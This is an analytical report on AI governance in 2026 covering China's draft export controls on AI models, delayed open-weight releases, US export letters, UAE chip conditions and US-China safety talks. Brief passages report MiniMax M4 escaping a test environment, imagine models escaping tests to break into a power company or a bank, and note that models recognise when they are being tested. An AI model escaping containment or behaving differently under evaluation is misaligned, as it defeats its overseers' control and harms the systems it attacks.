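The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value of the deal. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained in published answers to journalists that the company itself decides whether its technology is on the list.

Registration differs from a licence because the announcement provides for no approval or waiting period. Once a company has registered, it can apparently export even a technology on the proposed list of bans, unless another rule prevents it. But the ministry learns of the deal beforehand and has time to intervene.

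The rule on foreign control closely matches a recent case. Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's investment regulator prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. *跑不了了,中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, describes the case as a major reason for the new controls. If that is right, Beijing wants to keep both valuable companies and dangerous AI abilities in China.

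### The draft catalogue and its three tests

The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The banned technologies include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence. The spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure and endanger "common security". The American government tests models for cyber ability for a similar reason, so the draft is some evidence that both governments fear the same danger.

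The controls could also hinder defence. A Chinese laboratory that built a good tool for finding flaws would need a licence to give the underlying technology to foreign software maintainers. The ban could prevent the laboratory from supplying a system to a foreign safety institute that wanted to test its own defences against malicious code from that system.

荣智慧 sets out the provisions on models. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, central government work or critical infrastructure. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence. So would the core technology of any model that meets at least one of three tests:

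- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- ability among the ten best in the world.

The compute test probably matters least for Chinese companies, many of which build sparse models. According to MiniMax, its new M4 model has 2.74 trillion parameters in total, well above a two-trillion-parameter threshold, but only 66 billion are active. By the usual approximation for training compute, M4 would need about 250 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than six times as many as in the worked examples for the threshold rules.

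荣智慧 names Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as other models above two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is too small to meet the size threshold but qualifies because of its ranking. It is unclear which ranking officials would use. A model could also stop needing a licence because improved competitors had pushed it out of the top ten, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

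China has therefore proposed a rule at 10^26 FLOP, but the Forbes article cannot have been referring to it, because the article appeared in July, three months before the proposal. The rule also has a different purpose from the American state laws and South Korea's act. None of the three tests measures danger, and meeting one would lead to export licensing, not an assessment of biological or cyber risk.

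Under the draft, an agent system that can reliably split a task into 20 or more steps, or choose accurately among at least 200 outside tools, could also need a licence. Designs for chips made with processes of 14 nanometres or below could need one too, though companies could still sell finished chips. The controls on computing clusters start at 10,000 accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

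The ministries are not known to have published a final catalogue since the comment period closed on 15 November, and the announcement sets no date for one. The 10^26 test is still a proposal, but the registration duty continues.

### What the draft means for Chinese open-weight models

The spokesperson distinguished between letting foreigners use a model and moving the technology itself out of China. The table shows how that distinction applies to a model that meets one of the three tests.

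| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment once the catalogue is final |
|---|---|
| Website, app or paid online access from software | No export licence |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| Company publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Company installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Company installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | Export licence |
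| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

An automatic licence is close to a formality, and the spokesperson said that in most cases companies could export as soon as they had filed. The draft would therefore leave Chinese companies largely free to publish weights. But it would add a legal step before publication, which the government could later turn into a real review. Once the weights are published, they count as public and the controls no longer apply.

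Companies seem to treat open release as already covered by the registration duty, presumably because an open licence permits use abroad. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. The form requires details of a recipient, so it is poorly suited to open weights, which anyone can download.

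The exclusion for public technology favours open models over closed ones. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fall outside the proposed controls because their weights are already available, as 荣智慧 points out, while the closed ERNIE 5.0 does not. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy than as a measure solely to stop dangerous models from spreading, because nobody can control a model once it is published. Chinese developers have won users around the world with open models, and the spokesperson listed support for open source among the draft's aims.

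### MiniMax M4 and other delayed weights

MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December 2026 without publishing its weights. According to TrustList's software directory entry *MiniMax M4*, the company has promised to release them after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. Meanwhile, foreign developers can pay to use the model online, which the draft does not control.

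The main reason seems to be what M4 did in tests. Ma reports that, according to MiniMax, it broke modern encryption schemes that had passed expert review and had no publicly known break. It also found serious unknown flaws in widely used open-source code and combined flaws to escape from a test environment. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), which relies on the South China Morning Post, adds that developers had submitted several of the broken algorithms to NIST. (A submitted algorithm is only a candidate, so this does not mean that M4 broke a standard in use.)

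MiniMax reserved the stronger version for approved Chinese research institutions, much as American developers have released their most cyber-capable models to selected defenders first. But in each country, the selected defenders are mostly domestic. NIST would have good reason to examine a model that breaks algorithms submitted to the agency, but under MiniMax's terms it cannot get the version best suited to that work. MiniMax could still send NIST a description of the attacks.

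No official order is known to have caused the delay. MiniMax had registered its open releases in October, and Announcement No. 48 does not require a safety evaluation before publication. The company may have received informal advice from the government or feared being blamed for an attack.

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August but held back its weights for about two months. They became public in October, while the draft catalogue was open for comment, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports. Under DeepSeek's December policy, publication depends on how a model compares with its rivals. Ma also mentions reports of new restrictions at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot. Chinese developers still publish strong models, but several now do so in stages, a change that came from the companies rather than from a safety law.

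### Open weights in European and American law

The EU exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from preparing the usual technical documentation and from supplying information to companies that build on the model, but they must still meet copyright duties. A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and share it, so a ban on commercial use disqualifies it.

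The exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. The provider of an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the same safety duties as the provider of a closed one, unless it rebuts the presumption that its model poses such a risk. The Code of Practice adjusts one of these duties by requiring signatories to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish or securely delete them, and not at all if anyone can already download a more capable model. This last exception is sensible because a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

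US federal law has no equivalent rule. California's SB 53 covers both open and closed models, but its provisions on securing weights apply only to weights that a developer has not released. Under federal export rules, technology that anyone can obtain freely generally counts as "published" and needs no licence. China's draft contains a similar exclusion, but it also adds an automatic licence at the moment of release, which the United States does not have.

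A developer of an open-weight model could therefore have to complete a safety assessment in Europe, publish a report in California and make an export filing in China. Only the European rules set a risk test that the model must pass before release, and that test applies only to companies that have signed the code.

### American controls on models and chips

The US government came close to a general control on weights in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" rule. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but open-weight models were exempt. The rule also sorted countries into tiers for chip purchases. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

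The June 2026 action against Anthropic took a narrower legal form: an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce tells one company that it needs a licence for particular items. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step as unprecedented because it extended export controls to both AI models and access to them. The letter covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A July trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government lists the withdrawal of the order among the week's main events.

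The United States thus restricted online access to a model, which China's draft does not do. The American approach does more to keep dangerous capabilities from foreigners, since an attacker can do a lot of damage without having the weights. It is also harder on ordinary customers, as happened when Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. The letter applied to only one company and has been withdrawn, so the United States now has no general control on access to frontier models. The department could send another letter at any time.

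Controls on chips are older and broader. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In January 2026, the Commerce Department relaxed the restrictions on chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. South Korean companies make much of the world's fast memory for AI chips, and since December 2024 American rules have limited sales of this memory to China, even when it is made in Korea, if the factory relies on American technology.

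According to 荣智慧, Washington is also planning to restrict imports of Chinese optical parts and power systems for data centres. Both governments are therefore extending their controls while talking of shared risks. Chinese developers have adapted in part by using domestic chips, and M4 runs on processors from Huawei and Alibaba as well as Nvidia. This weakens the case for using chips as leverage in any future safety agreement, because Washington could not offer access to American chips in return for inspections or testing if China no longer needed them.

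### The conditions on chips for the UAE

The UAE wants to host some of the world's largest data centres and depends on American chips to do it. When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE also committed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

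In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. The full terms are not public, but they may resemble those of the department's 2024 programme for trusted foreign data centres. Operators in that programme had to guard their sites and networks, screen customers, report on their use of the chips and accept visits from American officials. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

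The UAE's security safeguards for frontier AI probably come more from Washington's conditions than from Emirati law. Without those conditions, no published Emirati rule specific to frontier AI would require G42 to protect model weights or screen the customers who rent its chips. G42's obligations to the US Commerce Department would remain even if the UAE repealed its own AI rules. The department can also refuse the next shipment, which would cost G42 far more than a typical fine.

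The UAE has an older law on exports of dual-use goods, which could apply if someone shipped restricted chips onwards, but it was not written for model weights. The safeguards are also partly the UAE government's own choice, since it accepted the American terms, but it has not turned them into a public rule for all developers.

The conditions on chips are meant to stop theft, diversion and unauthorised use. The announced terms do not require anyone to test whether a model could help make a pathogen. G42's biological and cyber thresholds come from its own framework, which it published three months before the Abu Dhabi announcement. The binding security safeguards therefore come from American licences and the testing from company policy, with Emirati law adding little to either.

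American conditions also have gaps. They cover facilities that use American chips, but not models trained elsewhere. The United States also has a reason not to enforce the terms too strictly, because it wants the UAE to buy American rather than Chinese hardware. China's draft would set a condition too. According to 荣智慧, a Chinese company would need a licence to export a complete 10,000-accelerator computing centre to the Middle East.

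The United States, South Korea and the UAE were among the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. South Korea and the UAE had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. The signatures are evidence that three of the five governments are politically aligned, but they are weaker evidence of common duties than a chip licence, since a declaration does not by itself allow the Commerce Department to stop a shipment or require a developer to test a model.

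### What other governments can test

It is unclear whether the US testing scheme restricts what a developer may show to foreign governments, because the detailed framework is secret. A foreign safety institute might qualify as one of the "trusted partners" that receive models early, or the confidentiality terms might exclude it. During the limited preview of GPT-5.6, the US government approved access customer by customer, so a foreign government would presumably have needed its approval too.

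Export controls can restrict access more directly. As written, the June letter to Anthropic would have required a licence before British, European or Korean officials could test Mythos or Fable. Commerce authorised release to some trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown, but it is unclear whether they included any foreign government.

A similar letter today could conflict with EU law, because the EU's AI Office can also demand access to a developer's models. If Washington required a licence for that access and withheld it, the developer would have to break either American or European law. The AI Act allows a fine only if the developer refused access intentionally or negligently, and the developer could argue that it had done neither. More probably, Washington and the EU would negotiate while the model stayed untested.

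European authorities have had some access to frontier models. The EU cybersecurity agency has tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but the AI Office has not announced an evaluation of its own under the AI Act.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute has no power to demand a model, and it is not publicly known to have tested a leading American model before release. It has worked with other institutes. In 2025 it and the European Commission took part in a joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Such exercises help governments agree on methods but don't guarantee access to the next powerful model.

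A government can download open weights and run any test on them without permission. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation to compare the company's models with American ones in 2025. As Chinese companies delay releasing their weights for good safety reasons, foreign testers cannot run such tests during the period when the results would be most useful. They can still test the online version, but only with its filters in place, and the developer can see the questions.

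The ministry's spokesperson said China wants to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and loss of control. They also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed in Shanghai in July to establish. Neither China's draft nor the published American rules contain a specific exception for giving a restricted model to a foreign government for safety testing. Such an exception could be limited to a named institute, a secure site and a fixed period. Without one, officials in Washington and Beijing would have to decide each request individually, and both have reasons to refuse the other.

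## How the similarities arise: talks, shared science and imitation

The five governments reached similar rules mainly by reading the same research and by copying from one another and from AI companies. Negotiation played a much smaller part, because most of the measures predate the talks. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, independent experts finished the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The United States and China did not hold official AI talks under President Trump until September 2026.

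One earlier meeting, the first AI safety summit, did shape what followed. Britain hosted it at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and all five governments signed its declaration, which placed no duties on developers. They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and also raised the problem of keeping advanced models under control. All five had therefore accepted a text containing the Strategic Foresight Group's main themes more than two years before the group's report.

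### The US–China talks

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. The agreement was closer to a plan to hold talks than to the protocol on dangerous models it is sometimes described as. Neither government appears to have published a text that defines a dangerous model or commits it to act on one. In DigiChina's collection of specialists' views, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang found the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

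The talks began in September with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, as Quartz (2026) had reported in July was the plan. The Biden administration had held one round of AI talks with China in 2024, but these were the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI, The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported.

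Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. Fears of catastrophe had pushed AI to the top of their agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

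The two governments' separate accounts of the summit agree on the dialogue, the channel and a further round of talks in November. The White House also said that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese release, as reported in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), still calls it artificial intelligence. The difference matters little in itself, though it suggests that the two sides could also understand the word "incident" differently.

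Even a loosely defined channel could be useful. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick call could correct the mistake, and the caller would not have to reveal how the model got in. That makes the channel easier to agree on than the Strategic Foresight Group's incident exchange, which would need technical detail to be of much use. Without that detail, though, the channel would not help the two countries learn much from each other's accidents.

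On 10 November, Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a wire report of the speech, he added that the two countries' approaches "will not always converge". Exchanging testing methods would be the closest the talks have come to making the two countries' practices more alike. Neither side appears to have published results from such an exchange yet.

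Nine days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He also said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position may be consistent with Bessent's plan, since comparing tests imposes no obligations, but it rules out turning the comparison into a common legal standard any time soon.

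Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would go much further if it covered every military decision that uses AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes it as applying to major ones and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The agreement also has little effect on the rules for developers, because the EU's AI Act and South Korea's act both exempt military AI.

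The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who speaks for each government

Neither Washington nor Beijing has one body clearly in charge of frontier risk. The US Treasury leads the dialogue with China, the NSA sets the cyber threshold for American models, and the Commerce Department tests models through CAISI and controls exports. In China, the Cyberspace Administration supervises public AI services, a centre under the industry ministry is building a safety benchmark, and two other ministries wrote the draft export rules. He Lifeng, who met Bessent in September, oversees economic policy.

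Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers that its model has escaped from a test and broken into an American bank's network. China's incident rules might not require the laboratory to report this, because the damaged network is abroad. If the laboratory told its provincial internet regulator anyway, an official there would have to understand why the case mattered to Washington and find whoever runs the new channel. The Treasury would then need the NSA or CISA to check the warning. Each step would take time, and neither government appears to have published a procedure for any of them.

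The talks still have some value. Bessent and He already know each other from the trade negotiations, and Treasury officials have had some exposure to frontier models because the department helped design the American testing framework. In an emergency, two senior politicians may act faster than two technical agencies. But they are badly placed to compare test methods, which requires people who have run the tests. CAISI could do this for the United States. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions formed in 2025 to represent the country in such discussions, but it has no regulatory powers.

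### What the forums decided

The international meetings of 2026 produced no binding duties for frontier developers, and only the UN dialogue brought all five governments together.

| Forum | Which of the five take part | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian | United States and EU; South Korea as a guest | Commitments on AI and children |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | All five | Discussion, with a second session in May 2027 |
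| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, but no Western country | 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it |
| Network of AI safety institutes | United States, EU and South Korea | Areas of consensus on automated evaluations |
| Manchester Compact | Four of the five belong to the G20; the UAE does not | A British proposal |

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the summer's meetings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, published in August by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed incident sharing and supply chains over lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the AI commitments that Tanner and colleagues describe concern children and include making chatbots suit the user's age. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima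 AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers, although officials had updated its reporting framework the month before.

The UN dialogue in July was the first AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This complicates the convergence claim, because governments that share a fear of dangerous models may still not treat them as the most urgent problem. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker stressed adoption and economic growth. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session.

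In 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI capability. Speakers at a Brookings discussion on 23 July regarded it as largely an "optics exercise" without clear commitments. Chinese commentators see it as a sign of growing influence. They argue that Washington sought talks partly because China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. The organisation may yet produce safety standards, but so far it is little more than an indication of which governments want to work with China.

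China and the UAE remain outside the network of safety institutes, which has done the most practical work on testing, and China has started to build a separate effort. In Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. Testing methods might move closer together if the two efforts compared results, but if they compete, a laboratory could pass one set of tests without knowing how it would do on the other.

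The most recent proposal came on 30 November, when the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The EU code already requires disclosure and independent checks from its signatories, so the EU would have little trouble agreeing. The United States would find it harder, given what Trump said in Shenzhen less than two weeks earlier.

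### The scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest example of a source that several governments share. It was commissioned at the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. It sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and makes no policy recommendations. China, the EU, South Korea and the UAE were among those that nominated advisers. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

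Participants in the Brookings discussion said agreement on risks was spreading from one forum to another, partly because of such reports. They traced SB 53's incident-reporting provisions to the safety report and to the expert report Governor Newsom had commissioned. They also said the safety report's three categories appear in Chinese AI law.

The claim about China is too strong if "law" means binding rules, because China's binding rules mostly concern content and services. The closest match to the international report's categories is in TC260's voluntary framework. Its inherent risks correspond roughly to malfunctions, its application risks to malicious use, and its secondary risks to systemic risks. TC260's 2024 version had only the first two classes, so the committee may well have taken the third from the international report. But anyone who sorts AI risks by cause could produce a similar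 list.

Shared evidence probably matters more than shared headings. The 2026 safety report warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes test results less reliable. TC260 makes the same point in Framework 3.0, citing industry reports. Chinese and Western officials could reach the same conclusion without negotiating because American companies had published the results. Such convergence depends on companies continuing to publish, and they may become more reluctant as their findings become more useful to attackers and rivals.

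Tanner and colleagues also describe a new UN scientific panel, whose 40 members presented their first report in Geneva. Participants noticed that it covers many of the same issues as the International AI Safety Report, including biosecurity and gaps in how developers measure risk before release. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so the overlap is not independent confirmation. Neither report makes policy recommendations, so a government can endorse the findings without accepting any particular rule. This helps explain why agreement on risks has spread faster than agreement on duties.

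The Singapore Consensus sets out shared research priorities, much as the safety reports set out shared evidence. Scientists from American, Chinese and other institutions agreed on the first version in 2025, and a second followed in 2026. The first version divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. Competitors have good reason to cooperate on these topics because a reliable way to switch off a misbehaving model, for example, helps everyone and gives nobody much of a commercial lead. The consensus binds no government, but it gives testers in rival countries a common vocabulary, and some of those testers advise the officials who write the rules.

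### Companies that work in several markets

METR's sample shows that a developer selling in California, Europe and South Korea can reuse most of one safety framework. Officials in all three places then receive similar documents from that company, even if their laws require different things.

Companies have also influenced the rules. The leading developers already had safety frameworks, and the drafters of the EU code and the California statute turned that practice into obligations. This explains much of the similarity between the code and the statute, and why both leave so much of a framework's content to the developer.

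A company cannot always use the same framework everywhere. OpenAI's framework needs an addition on manipulation for the EU. The leading American companies do not sell in mainland China, so they cannot introduce their practices there directly.

Practices can also reach China when a company copies them. DeepSeek's policy borrows the EU code's list of dangers, and the company now uses that list in its release decisions without any agreement between the two governments. It may have wanted to prepare for European regulators, reassure foreign customers or avoid having to write a new list.

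### Borrowed thresholds and definitions

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than that number of "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but by then California legislators had used the same number and phrase in SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, but legislators used the number and phrase again in SB 53. New York uses them too, and South Korea's decree uses the same number.

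| What the texts share | Earlier text | Later text | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line and its wording | Biden's 2023 order | SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Strong: same number and phrase |
| Compute line | Biden's 2023 order | South Korea's decree | Fairly strong: same number |
| Catastrophic risk and critical incidents | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Conclusive: almost the same text |
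| Seven sources of lost control | EU code | DeepSeek's policy | Strong: same items in the same order |
| Export licences at 10^26, with looser treatment of open weights | US rule of January 2025 | China's draft of October 2026 | Suggestive: similar design |
| Three classes of risk | International AI Safety Report | TC260 framework | Weak: similar categories |

The two state laws are the only case in the table where officials are known to have worked together. According to Tanner and colleagues, New York and California coordinated how they define AI incidents because different methods would make their reports hard to compare.

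China's draft export catalogue may have copied a rival's control after the rival had abandoned it. In trade policy, China has often answered American measures with similar ones, so any imitation here could be retaliation.

Agreement among governments on a threshold near 10^26 FLOP is weak evidence that danger begins there, because later legislators copied the figure rather than reaching it through their own study of frontier models. Biden's officials chose it in 2023 mainly because it was above every model then in existence. The legislators who followed adopted a convenient number, along with its defects. The EU's lower threshold dates from the same months, when negotiators wanted to cover the strongest models already on the market.

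The legal similarity matters wherever the number came from, because a developer planning a training run of 2×10^26 operations must check the rules in both California and South Korea. The borrowed rules could still diverge if South Korea drops its compute test or New York's new office adds its own requirements.

### Brookings and the widening divide

Tanner and colleagues base their headline on the rival institutions that the United States and China are building, Pax Silica and China's new cooperation organisation. Pax Silica gained ten members in June, including the EU. South Korea and the UAE were already members, so the American-led group now includes all five jurisdictions except China. Participants in the Brookings discussion worried that the two groups would encourage governments to see AI governance as a choice between two blocs. They also thought that the United States and China might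 split over technical standards for AI agents.

Events since August support much of this. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). The September summit launched the AI dialogue but left the competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). China published its draft export controls three weeks later.

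The best reply is that these institutions divide countries over trade, supply chains and influence, while the convergence claim concerns dangers and safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s while leading opposing alliances. The Brookings participants themselves saw agreement on AI risks growing across forums. Since the article appeared, Washington and Beijing have agreed on an incident channel, which suggests that they share some fears.

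The reply is good on wording but much weaker on practice, because testing methods become similar when testers work together, and the main network for this still excludes China. The article is also weak evidence of a trend, since it combines a briefing with an anonymised summary of one discussion and does not measure the divide at two dates. It shows that the divide is wide, and probably that it is growing on trade and institutions.

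Since the June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, many members of the American-led Pax Silica have wanted assurances that they will keep access to American frontier models. A division between countries that have such models and countries that depend on them could matter as much to South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as the division between the United States and China.

### Chatham House and the need for a crisis

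Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that governments may act together quickly only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. There are good precedents for this. Governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's Mythos changed the Trump administration's mind about testing, and the Hugging Face hack changed OpenAI's mind about SB 53.

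However, the EU, South Korea and California all passed frontier AI laws before any AI catastrophe, and the US and China opened their new channel without first going through a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. The two positions are also compatible, because Chatham House is writing about global governance, whereas national rules can grow more alike as each legislature passes its own laws, without a treaty or an emergency. Chatham House's argument is strongest for the parts of the Strategic Foresight Group's compact that need a common institution, such as the incident exchange and the ban on unacceptable systems.

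A crisis could also drive governments apart. Governments agreed on the Chernobyl conventions quickly, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for almost 30 years and could host the negotiations. AI has no comparable body. If a Chinese model caused a major attack on American hospitals, Congress would probably want sanctions before shared safety tests. When the US government was alarmed by two Anthropic models in June, it barred foreign users from them, including users in allied countries. After a worse scare, other governments might copy that response as readily as they copied a compute threshold.
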